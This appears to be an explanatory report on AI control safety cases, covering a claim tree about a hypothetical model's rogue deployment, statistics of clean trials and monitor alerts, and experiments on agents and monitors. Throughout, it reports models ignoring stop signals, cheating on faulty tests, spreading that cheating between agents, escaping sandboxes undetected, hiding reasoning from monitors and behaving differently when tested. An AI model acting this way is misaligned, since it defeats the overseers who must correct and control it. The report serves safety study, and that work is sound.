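The imaginary claim is that M has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance, over three months, of starting a rogue deployment that survives for more than an hour. Such a deployment could survive the hour in three ways, and the company has to make all of them unlikely. M could start it by a route that nobody watches. M could use a watched route without setting off an alert in the first half-hour. Or the alert could come in time, but without anyone stopping the copies in the remaining half-hour.

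| Sub-claim | Evidence | A defeater |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company watches every route by which M could start a job | An inventory of permissions, and a search by outside testers | An account from an abandoned project still works and is missing from the inventory |
| On those routes, an unrecorded job sets off an alert within 30 minutes | A red team's attempts, made with M itself | M could find better attempts than the red team did |
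| The monitoring model does not cover for M | Tests suggesting that it is too limited to scheme | It performed below its real ability in the tests |
| Staff stop the job within 30 minutes of an alert | Timed drills, including some at night | After months of false alarms, the night shift no longer hurries |

The sub-claim about the monitoring model belongs under the one about alerts, because a monitor that covered for M would raise no alerts. This sub-claim is an inability argument inside a control argument. If the company asked another AI to check the inventory of permissions and accepted the result without verifying it, it would add a deference argument and a new defeater, because the checker might overlook the same things as the people who drew up the inventory. Researchers at AISI and Redwood Research built on the same four categories in their 2025 sketch of a safety case for control.

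A company can answer a defeater by fixing the problem, by showing that it doesn't apply, or by recording it as a remaining risk and saying openly why it accepts that risk.

The tree also shows how demanding the 0.1% limit at the top is. Any one of the three failures breaks the claim, so their probabilities roughly add up. If each had a probability of 0.03%, the total would be 0.09%, just under the limit. Few companies could credibly claim that their night shift fails to respond in time to fewer than one in 3,000 alerts.

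### An outside review of Google DeepMind's case

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues reviewed it externally in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, a safety-engineering method for checking whether any credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Google DeepMind clarified the main claim beforehand and was able to comment on a draft, but the reviewers otherwise relied on public documents. METR had closer contact with Anthropic when it reviewed the company's risk reports.

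Google DeepMind argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning that it knows facts about its own situation and can use them. If so, showing that a model lacks either ability is enough to rule out such harm. Five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

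Barrett and colleagues doubted that it does. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. These incidents show that one change, accepted under ordinary oversight, can cause enormous damage without exceptional stealth, though both were accidents and so don't show what a scheming model would do.

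The situational awareness tests also overlapped. Nine of the eleven checked whether the model would notice that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. Of the five stealth tests, they thought two gave meaningful support to the case and two were weak evidence against it, including one in which models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time.

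The reviewers asked whether each result was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. A model without situational awareness would fail these tests, but so would a model that has it and uses the tools badly or chooses not to act on it. They concluded that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't reliably do the tasks, and only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities that matter in deployment. They didn't put numbers on this support because the numbers would have been too subjective and the tests overlapped.

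Several terms in the case were too vague for an outsider to check. The case gave no threshold for severe harm, so the reviewers set their own (over $1 billion in losses, over 100 deaths or thousands of casualties). "Internal deployment" could have meant deployment within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The reviewers modelled the deployed system as eleven components, including memory, tools, monitors and human reviewers. Google DeepMind's tests covered only one of them, the language model.

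The most important problem for control is that Google DeepMind's inability argument depends partly on human oversight. The reviewers noted this early but did not develop the point. A model needs the stealth of the most skilled humans only if people watch it about as effectively as they watch employees. The case therefore depended on safeguards that it neither described in detail nor tested, which makes it partly a control argument without a control evaluation. Google DeepMind listed relevant defeaters, including that agents work faster than people and that economic pressure might weaken oversight, but did not answer them.

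The reviewers applied the standard for a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case for one or meant it as research. The case is stronger when judged as research. The reviewers praised it as unusually open about its structure and weaknesses, commended Google DeepMind for publishing the tests, and said that the gaps reflected the state of the field. Google DeepMind intended the case to apply for only about four months, to Gemini 2.5 Pro and its immediate successors. A short period suits this kind of case because developers are actively trying to build some of the abilities that would invalidate it, such as an agent's understanding of its situation, which makes the agent more useful.

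### The objection from safety engineers

More broadly, Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers have borrowed the safety case because of its record in other industries but left out much of the practice that produced that record. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not because the test planes didn't crash. AI developers tend to start a safety case once the model exists, and to argue that the model is safe because they found nothing wrong with it. In established practice, engineers start the safety case at the design stage, keep it up to date until the system goes out of service, and log every hazard and what they did about it.

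Some cases attach evidence directly to a claim, with no argument in between. In one published example, the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence. Barrett and colleagues found the same fault in Google DeepMind's case. The fault matters because the missing argument is where the developer would have to explain why a system that fails a test in the laboratory would also fail in the company's real systems.

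Their largest worry is "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a document that exists so that someone can sign it. They note a similar criticism from Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases make developers reason worse and would prefer that developers concentrate on collecting evidence.

Defenders have a good answer to this for the model, but not for the systems around it. A control claim assumes that development produced a scheming model despite everyone's care, so a record of careful training can't support it. The monitors, permissions and shutdown procedures are ordinary engineering, and their history matters a great deal, especially if earlier agents wrote some of the code. A reviewer would want the kind of record that Feakins and colleagues describe for these parts.

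The critics also concede that the AI literature tests systems rigorously and that many quantitative methods from safety engineering may not work for large neural networks. Clymer and colleagues recommended that auditors keep checking a safety case during deployment and revoke approval if new evidence undermined it.

The two groups disagree about "risk cases", which are arguments that a system is dangerous. Clymer and colleagues wanted an outside team to write one so that the decision-maker would hear both sides. Feakins and colleagues reply that Britain's Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that the inventor of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. The review of Google DeepMind's safety case is some evidence for Clymer and colleagues' view. The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, wrote three counter-arguments of their own, and found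 serious problems with only four person-months of work.

### What a run of clean trials proves

The simplest way to put a number on a sub-claim is to run the system many times and count the failures. For dangerous failures, the developer hopes to count none. Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n trials all go well is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

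(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which holds when p is small. So n trials without a failure give a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials would be less than 5%.

After 10,000 clean trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. If the company's agents do a million tasks a month, this result is compatible with up to 300 failures a month. A single failure in the 10,000 trials would have raised that limit to about 470. Lowering it to one failure a month would take three million clean trials. The same formula applies to the night shift in the claim tree. To show a failure rate below 0.03%, the company would need 10,000 successful drills, or over 100 a day for three months.

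Suppose rogue deployments struck tasks at random, as accidents do. M does three million tasks in the three months, so keeping the chance of even one failure below 1 in 1,000 requires a failure rate below about 1 in 3 billion per task. Showing that would take nine billion trials without a failure, or about two million years of agent time at two hours per task.

Aviation faced the same problem. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy under test would run for an average of more than 1.1 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one.

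A requirement of at most one catastrophic failure per billion hours can be justified. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with that failure rate still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't help enough, because the frequent ones show up first and the rest take longer and longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, agrees that tests can put an upper bound on the rate of unsafe failures, but says the bound is in practice too high for systems such as avionics.

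Twenty years on, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found their message still valid, though faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. With more trials, they wrote, other doubts become more important, such as whether the test set-up and the method for judging outputs can be trusted. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit. How much a developer can show depends on the system, the evidence the developer can collect and how much testing it can afford.

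AI developers can easily run many trials, since they can start thousands of copies of an agent at once. Judging the results is harder, because someone or something has to decide whether each run was clean, and a run may have several hundred steps. If the judge notices only half of all failures, the limit after n apparently clean trials is 6/n, and the 300 failures a month become 600.

### A system that chooses when to misbehave

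The 3/n limit holds only if the trials resemble real use, as Littlewood and Strigini stressed, and the failure rate stays the same. These are reasonable assumptions for a brake cable, which snaps under the same load in the laboratory and on the road. A scheming agent chooses when to misbehave, so its failure rate would be close to zero in testing but different in deployment. Ten thousand trials without a failure would put an upper limit only on the rate in testing.

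The trials are also not independent. Ten thousand runs of one model give ten thousand observations of how it handles bugs, but far fewer of its aims. If training produced a model that acts on its aims only when a particular kind of opportunity arises, every copy will do the same, so ten thousand trials without that opportunity reveal little more about those aims than one trial would.

Control evaluations avoid this problem because the red team makes M try and counts how often it succeeds. If the safeguards stop all 3,000 of 3,000 attempts, the upper limit on M's success rate is 1 in 1,000. That would satisfy the imaginary claim as long as the company stops using M after the first attempt it catches. If the company kept using M, 1,000 attempts at that rate would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

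But a scheming model would not pick its attempts at random. Suppose the red team spread its 3,000 attempts evenly over 100 strategies. Each strategy then had only 30 trials, so the limit for any one of them is about 10%, and M would choose the one most likely to work. Strategies that the red team never thought of had no trials. The strength of the result therefore depends on how good the red team is, and running more trials of the same strategies will not change that.

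### One real alert in 1,100

A company also needs numbers for its monitors, and here the difficulty is that serious misbehaviour is presumably very rare. Suppose one task in a million is bad. The monitor has a recall of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of the bad tasks, and it wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. The share of alerts that are real is

(0.9 × 0.000001) / (0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0009,

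or about 1 in 1,100. In a month with a million tasks, the monitor raises about 1,000 false alarms and will probably, but not certainly, flag the one bad task.

Raising recall hardly changes this ratio, whereas reducing false alarms does:

| Monitor | Alerts per million tasks | Share that are real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% recall, 0.1% false alarms | about 1,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 100% recall, 0.1% false alarms | about 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
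| 90% recall, 0.01% false alarms | about 100 | 1 in 110 |
| The first monitor, then a second check on its alerts with 90% recall and 1% false alarms | about 11 | 1 in 13 |

The second check seems worthwhile even though it lowers the combined recall to 81%, but this calculation assumes that the two monitors make their mistakes independently. Butler and Finelli criticised the same assumption about separately written aviation programs, finding that experiments couldn't justify it at the levels of reliability that aircraft need. Two monitors built from similar AI models probably have even more weaknesses in common. Clymer and colleagues ask developers to address simultaneous failures separately, because these can be catastrophic without any warning from smaller failures.

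Reviewing a thousand alerts a month is manageable. At 20 minutes each, they take about 330 hours, or the working time of two people, which is a small expense for a company whose agents do a million tasks. Some false alarms are also useful because they reveal honest mistakes, which were most of what Google DeepMind's prototype monitor found.

Keeping reviewers attentive is harder than paying for them. Each of the two reviewers would read about 500 alerts a month and see a real one roughly every two months. Barrett and colleagues list alert fatigue and the habit of trusting automated systems too much among the predictable weaknesses of human oversight. If tired reviewers dismissed one real alert in four, effective recall would fall from 90% to 68%.

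The recall figure is an estimate. Real cases are rare, so the company has to create examples of misbehaviour and count how many the monitor flags. If it flags 90 out of 100, the true recall could easily be anywhere from 82% to 95%, and the estimate applies only to misbehaviour like the examples.

### When the test itself may be wrong

A careful calculation can still come from a bad test. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied this problem for disasters with very low estimated probabilities, such as the fear that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth. An expert report gives the probability of the disaster on the assumption that the report's own argument is sound. Write X for the disaster and A for "the argument is sound". The probability that matters is

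P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report estimates the probability of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed. If it is flawed, the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. The total probability is then just over one in a million, which is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

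The same formula makes sense of the warning in Redwood Research's 2024 essay that a measured risk below 1% is probably more like 5% to 20%. For illustration, suppose the evaluation is sound with a probability of 90%. If it is unsound, it says nothing useful about the safeguards, so treat their failure as a coin toss. The result is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%.

If we keep the coin toss, the essay's range of 5% to 20% corresponds to a chance of between about 8% and 39% that the evaluation is unsound. The lower end isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues say an argument can fail in its background theory, its model of the particular situation or its calculations. In a control evaluation, these might be the assumptions about how a scheming model would act, the resemblance between the test environment and the real cluster, and the code that scores the results. If the first two each have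 a 95% chance of being good enough and the scoring code has a 99.7% chance of being correct, the whole evaluation has only a 90% chance of being sound.

Running more trials does little to resolve doubt about whether the evaluation is sound. If the developer lowered the measured risk tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, the total risk would fall only from 5.9% to 5.1%. Halving the chance that the evaluation is unsound would instead lower the total to about 3.5%.

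The imaginary claim is much harder to support. Even if the evaluation found no risk, a total below 1 in 1,000 would require the chance of an unsound evaluation to be below 1 in 500. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They treat this as a lower bound on serious error, since many flawed papers are never retracted. AI control is unlikely to do better, because it is a young field and the systems it tests may be working against the tests.

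Ord and colleagues note that a flawed test can generally overstate a risk as easily as understate it, but a very low estimate has almost no room to be too high. They argue that such estimates still have value despite this doubt, because a second, independent argument can reduce it. Suppose two evaluations each have a 10% chance of being unsound, and the measured risk of 1% stands if at least one is sound. If they fail independently, both are unsound only 1% of the time, and the total risk falls from 5.9% to about 1.5%. If the second is unsound in half the cases where the first is, the total is again about 3.5%.

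Two evaluations run by the same staff in the same test environment would share most of their possible flaws. They would share fewer if separate teams ran them in separate environments, but both teams could still get a false result from a model that hides its abilities whenever it recognises a test.

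## What controlled experiments on agents and monitors show

The calculations about model M used invented failure rates, and experiments can replace some of them with measured ones. Researchers change one condition, keep the others fixed and count how often the outcome changes. They can work out by argument that a monitor might miss something, but they have to measure how often it does and how much another safeguard would lower that rate. Greenblatt and colleagues published the founding experiment of AI control in 2023. They had a strong model try to defeat several sets of safeguards and counted how often each set stopped it.

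### Whether agents stop when told to

Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position: AI Safety Requires Effective Controllability*, asked whether an agent obeys an explicit limit or a signal to stop, which is a simpler problem than scheming. Their benchmark, ControlBench (May 2026), has 900 tasks. Each task specifies a job for the agent, a control condition such as a stop signal, a behaviour the agent must not complete, and a criterion for judging whether it went ahead anyway.

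The tasks cover six kinds of risk, with 150 tasks for each:

- keeping unauthorised access to a system
- tampering with software that others trust
- running unauthorised operations on a machine
- extracting hidden instructions or private settings
- getting around policies and permissions
- gathering information about internal systems

Li and colleagues generated a large pool of candidate tasks using a range of adversarial prompting strategies, then filtered the pool with a language model. People then revised the tasks and chose the final set.

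The main tests used OpenClaw, software that lets a language model plan and use tools, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the model. Li and colleagues compared the plain agent with two safeguarded versions. One used SafeSkills, a set of publicly available safety add-ons. The other used AutoSkills, which automatically chooses the agent's add-ons and steers its actions. The table shows the share of tasks in which the agent continued toward the forbidden result.

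| Tasks | No added safeguards | SafeSkills | AutoSkills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 900 | 63% | 58% | 59% |
| Gathering information about internal systems | 93% | 90% | 91% |
| Keeping unauthorised access | 75% | 71% | 72% |

SafeSkills prevented about one failure in thirteen. If we treat the three runs as separate samples of 900, chance could easily produce a gap of about 4.5 percentage points. The improvement from SafeSkills is therefore barely detectable, and AutoSkills may have had no effect.

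In many of the failures, the agent acknowledged the restriction, added a word of caution and kept working toward the forbidden goal. A reviewer who read only its final message would have thought it more obedient than it was. But Li and colleagues count an agent as failing if it attempts a prohibited action or merely provides enough detail for someone else to carry on, so the 63% failure rate does not measure how often agents did damage.

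Both safeguards depend on the agent's cooperation. Li and colleagues propose an outer layer that would block or end an agent's actions whatever the agent does, but they didn't build or test one, so ControlBench can't show how well it would work. ControlBench does show that a company can't count an agent's obedience as a safeguard. When staff shut down one of M's jobs on the cluster, the shutdown must work without M's agreement.

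### Monitors have less to read

If agents don't reliably keep to their limits, the company has to notice when they break them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one frontier agent reviews another's actions and chain of thought, the reasoning the other agent writes while planning those actions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls this readable reasoning a "new and fragile" opportunity for safety. It is fragile because nothing forces a model to write down all the reasoning it uses.

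In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews in *Loss of Oversight* to assess how oversight was likely to change. Taylor personally thought at the time that people could usually catch AI systems that deliberately did bad things, but might be playing on "easy-mode". AISI then began using its tests of unreleased models to track the properties that monitoring depends on. On December 2, 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

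The figures below come from 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the study.

| Property | Earlier models | Recent models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardest maths problem solved without written working, measured by the time a strong competition student would need | about 6 minutes | about 40 minutes (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Leaving specified content out of written reasoning when instructed to | less able | more able, but with difficulty over tens of thousands of words |
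| Share of attempts to leave a simulated sandbox that succeeded without an alert | under 15% | 45% (Claude Mythos 5.2), 32% (the newest model, codenamed DERWENT) |

A monitor of written reasoning can check only what the model writes. A model that can do maths that takes a student 40 minutes, without writing down any of the steps, might also plan a short act of sabotage that way. But competition maths is only a rough guide to planning, and both time figures are estimates of how hard the problems are.

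The 45% applies only to a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off, in the weakest sandbox that AISI simulated, with a monitor that saw only the agent's actions. It also excludes the runs in which the model refused, which made up 64% of the total. Counting those runs, the model escaped undetected about 16% of the time (0.36 × 0.45). The 45% is the right figure for a control claim, which assumes that the model tries to escape, though the 16% would be a better guide to what happens when someone simply asks this model to do so.

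A monitor that also read the reasoning would probably miss fewer attempts. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, OpenAI researchers found that monitors that read the chain of thought did better than monitors that saw only actions. That advantage may be shrinking. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng.com), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was significantly less monitorable, and Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was less monitorable than earlier versions.

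AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning. In the sandbox test, the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex operations. But AISI sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own.

Asking an agent what it did is an unreliable way to find out. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat in tests, the models didn't consistently acknowledge the attempts, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Some models may have misunderstood the rules.

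Developers can also examine a model's internal activity with interpretability tools. Taylor thought in May that these tools could usually find hidden goals that researchers had built into a model, if the model was aware of them. Goals that arose by accident during training may be harder to find. The company that runs M could therefore use these tools as an additional check, but it shouldn't base its claim about alerts on them.

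### Cheating that spreads between agents

AISI's sandbox test and ControlBench mostly concern what a single agent does, but companies often run agents in teams that build on each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that tested whether one agent's cheating leads others to cheat. Vaid fixed the design and main analysis of each experiment before running it.

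Each agent received a programming task with a faulty test, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions forbade workarounds and told the agent to report the problem if it couldn't finish. An agent whose code passed the faulty test had cheated. In the team experiments, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' earlier submissions, which were usually labeled "accepted" or "rejected".

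Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record then cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of 68 lone agents who received that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who saw an empty record and did not receive the sentence.

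An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but cheating still spread. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, 59 also cheated. The reviewer ran on the same model as the agents it checked, so its high rejection rate is mildly encouraging for companies that use one copy of a model to check another. However, it doesn't show that a scheming model would report its own copies.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Every agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but warnings from honest agents kept it to 12%. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. Cheating carried over more in a different experiment, where the same agent solved two problems in one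 conversation. After seeing an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% of agents cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty record.

About four-fifths of the agents used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an older Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

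These results are a serious problem for any safety claim that multiplies agents' failure rates together. Suppose a company has a second agent redo the first one's work, and the result is bad only if both cheat. If each independently cheats 7% of the time, both cheat in 0.07 × 0.07, or about 0.5%, of cases. But if the second agent cheats 94% of the time after seeing the first one's accepted cheat, both cheat in 0.07 × 0.94, or about 6.6%, of cases, 13 times as often. Adding a third agent would cut the risk to about 0.03% if the agents were independent, but only to 6.2% if each saw the earlier cheats.

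Clean trials also prove less when agents influence each other. If agents work in teams of m, and the outcomes of any two teammates have a correlation of ρ, then n trials give roughly as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent trials. With teams of 16 and a correlation of 0.5, for example, 10,000 trials are worth only about 1,200. If none of them fails, the 3/n limit on the failure rate is then about 0.26% instead of 0.03%. In the extreme case, where a whole team cheats or nobody does, the 10,000 trials amount to 625 observations and the limit is 0.48%.

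Bad behaviour also seems to have spread between agents in a real incident. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* says it is unclear how strong the effect was, because the agents exposed to the behaviour were probably already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decided which agents would see a cheat. A company whose agents share a code repository or a memory should therefore test them with that shared material. Testing them one at a time would probably underestimate the failure rate.

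### Artificial tasks and instructed models

Vaid gave every agent a faulty test, and Li and colleagues selected tasks in which the agent's goal conflicted with a restriction. Most ordinary work contains neither, so both studies' failure rates are too high as estimates for it. The comparisons between conditions probably carry over better than the rates. For example, an accepted cheat might also make cheating several times more common in a real project, even if the starting rate were much lower.

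Artificial environments can also make a system look safer than it is. A simulated cluster is likely to have fewer machines, old accounts and forgotten permissions than a real one, so it would likely give a scheming agent fewer opportunities. If M's red team worked only in a tidy copy of the company's cluster, its estimate of M's chance of success would probably be too low.

Telling a model to misbehave can bias results in either direction, depending on the question. In AISI's sandbox experiment, researchers told models to try to get out, so the success rates greatly overstate how often those models would escape in normal use. For a claim that the models are controlled, any bias probably understates the risk, because a model may try less hard when following an instruction than when pursuing an aim of its own. Mythos 5.2's many refusals suggest that instructed models don't always make a full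 effort.

Unprompted misbehaviour is better evidence of a model's inclinations than prompted misbehaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined a test in which Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be from 11% to 35%. The rate is probably much lower in ordinary coding work, because this was a hacking exercise with the model's cyber safeguards disabled. A test that finds no unprompted misbehaviour, however, is more likely to underestimate the rate, because the researchers may never have created an opportunity that the model would act on.

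### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is now common. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines in detail a narrower measure that Anthropic uses. An investigator uses interpretability tools to look for signs that the model privately treats the situation as a test, and an AI judge scores whether this affected a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 met that standard in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

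A short calculation shows why the difference between 96% and 43% matters. Let a be the share of test runs in which awareness affects the model's behaviour. Then

observed rate = a × (rate when aware) + (1 − a) × (rate when unaware).

Suppose researchers observe misbehaviour in 0.2% of runs, and the model never misbehaves when it is aware of the test. If it is aware in 96% of runs, it misbehaves in 5% of the rest (0.2% / 0.04). If it is aware in 43% of runs, it misbehaves in only about 0.35% of the rest. The 5% figure is probably too pessimistic, because a model can consider whether it is in a test without concluding that it is. A deployed model may also wrongly suspect that it is being tested, and behave well for that reason.

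The assumption that awareness of being tested removes all misbehaviour is just as uncertain. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. AISI can't rule out that models behave differently because they recognise its tests. After the incident with Mythos 5, AISI and Anthropic disagreed about why newer models had behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The possible explanations were better training and awareness of the evaluation, which have opposite implications for how the models would behave in use.

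Researchers can measure part of how knowing about a monitor changes an agent's behavior by varying what they tell the agent. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. A monitor may therefore perform better in tests on agents that don't know about it than in a company whose agents do.

In most tests of inclination, a model's awareness that it is being tested probably makes it look safer than it is. The same can happen in a control evaluation, where a scheming model has a reason to perform below its real ability. Awareness can also make a model look less safe, because a model that thinks the situation is an exercise may do things it would refuse to do to real people. For a control claim, overestimating safety is the more dangerous error, because it could lead a company to approve safeguards that the model can defeat.

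### Results that age

An earlier version of *Monitoring Monitorability* stated that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability, "even at the current frontier scale". OpenAI has since reported the significant decline in GPT-6 Astra, a newer model. The earlier result may have been right about the models it covered, but a company that relied on it for GPT-6 Astra would have overestimated how well its monitors worked. ControlBench's main results have a similar limitation because they come from GPT-5.2, an older model.

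Old measurements of ability are usually too low for new models, and old measurements of monitorability currently tend to be too favourable. Inclinations change less predictably between models. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage at roughly twice the rate of Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 did not appear to share the problem. Old results about inclinations are therefore less certain for newer models, but their age is no reason to assume that the newer models are worse.

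The changes may also be abrupt. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes among the limitations of its assessment the sudden shifts in capabilities and inclinations that can occur as models grow. Redwood Research (2026) warns that new designs could let models reason, or communicate with each other, in forms that people can't read, which could rapidly make monitoring much harder. Redwood wants companies to report regularly, with outside verification, how far their designs allow such reasoning and communication. Without that information, the company running M could replace it with a model that performs similarly on ordinary tasks and not realise that the old results no longer apply.

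## What risk reports and outside assessments show about agents in use

Experiments show how agents behave in situations researchers designed. Evidence about agents doing real work comes mostly from the companies that run them, because those companies hold the logs. Companies publish some of this evidence in risk reports, where they describe how their models could cause serious harm, what they do to prevent it and how much risk they think remains. METR has reviewed several of these reports and assessed four companies itself.

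The most detailed risk reports are Anthropic's, which cover sabotage, the company's word for harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that make a later catastrophe more likely. Examples include a rogue deployment, a flaw hidden in the company's code, and a long run of deliberately poor safety research.

### The pilot report of summer 2025

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) presented the first report as practice for obligations Anthropic might later have under its own safety policy. The report mainly concerns Claude Opus 4. Anthropic (2025) concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". The company gave no numerical estimate because it did not think it understood the routes to catastrophe well enough for its staff to agree on one.

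The conclusion rested on Opus 4's limited ability, its apparent motives, its similarity to earlier models and Anthropic's safeguards. The model made clear errors on tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work. It could not reliably hide what it was doing on complex tasks, even when told to. A pre-release audit found no dangerous goals that persisted across settings, although the model sometimes behaved very badly in extreme scenarios. Anthropic warned that the risk could rise substantially if any one of the four reasons weakened.

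Anthropic then went through nine pathways by which Opus 4 might contribute to a catastrophe, and rated each mitigating factor as weak, moderate or strong. For a rogue deployment lasting at least a few days, it rated both the model's lack of motive and its limited ability as moderate. The factors it rated as weak were monitoring before the launch, security after it, and the chance that staff would notice the missing computing power. Control is especially concerned with this outcome, but the argument here relied less on safeguards than on the model's lack of motive and limited ability.

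The pilot also lists conditions that would cast doubt on its conclusion for a later model, such as training with at least five times as much reinforcement learning (training by reward), or models running an important safety function almost entirely by themselves. When Anthropic published the pilot in October 2025, it had already released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which the pilot did not cover. Both recognised tests more often than Opus 4 did.

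### How much the Opus 4.6 report rests on motive

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, gave almost the same verdict, that the risk was "very low but not negligible". The supporting claims had changed because Opus 4.6 could often complete tasks that take a specialist hours. Anthropic now argued that its training was unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals, that its tests had found none, and that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests. It also argued that the model had limited ability to plan without visible reasoning or to carry out long plans, which made ambitious harm very difficult with the safeguards in place.

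METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses the argument. The table shows Anthropic's ratings of two mitigating factors alongside METR's response to the claim that each pathway adds little risk.

| Pathway | Lack of motive | Monitoring and related safeguards | METR's response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poor work across many safety research tasks | Strong | Weak | Mostly agreed |
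| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Moderate | Moderate | Agreed |
| Hidden flaws in code that would help later models | Moderate | Moderate | Agreed |
| Tampering with later models' training data | Strong | Moderate | Mostly agreed |
| Escape and independent operation | Moderate | Moderate | Agreed |
| Lasting rogue deployment inside Anthropic | Moderate | Weak | Agreed |
| Sabotage inside other AI developers | Moderate | Moderate | Agreed |
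| Sabotage of decisions in major governments | Strong | Weak | Mostly agreed |

Anthropic did not rate its safeguards as strong for any pathway. METR withheld full agreement only on the three pathways where Anthropic relied most on the model's lack of motive, because METR doubted that the tests of motive were sensitive enough.

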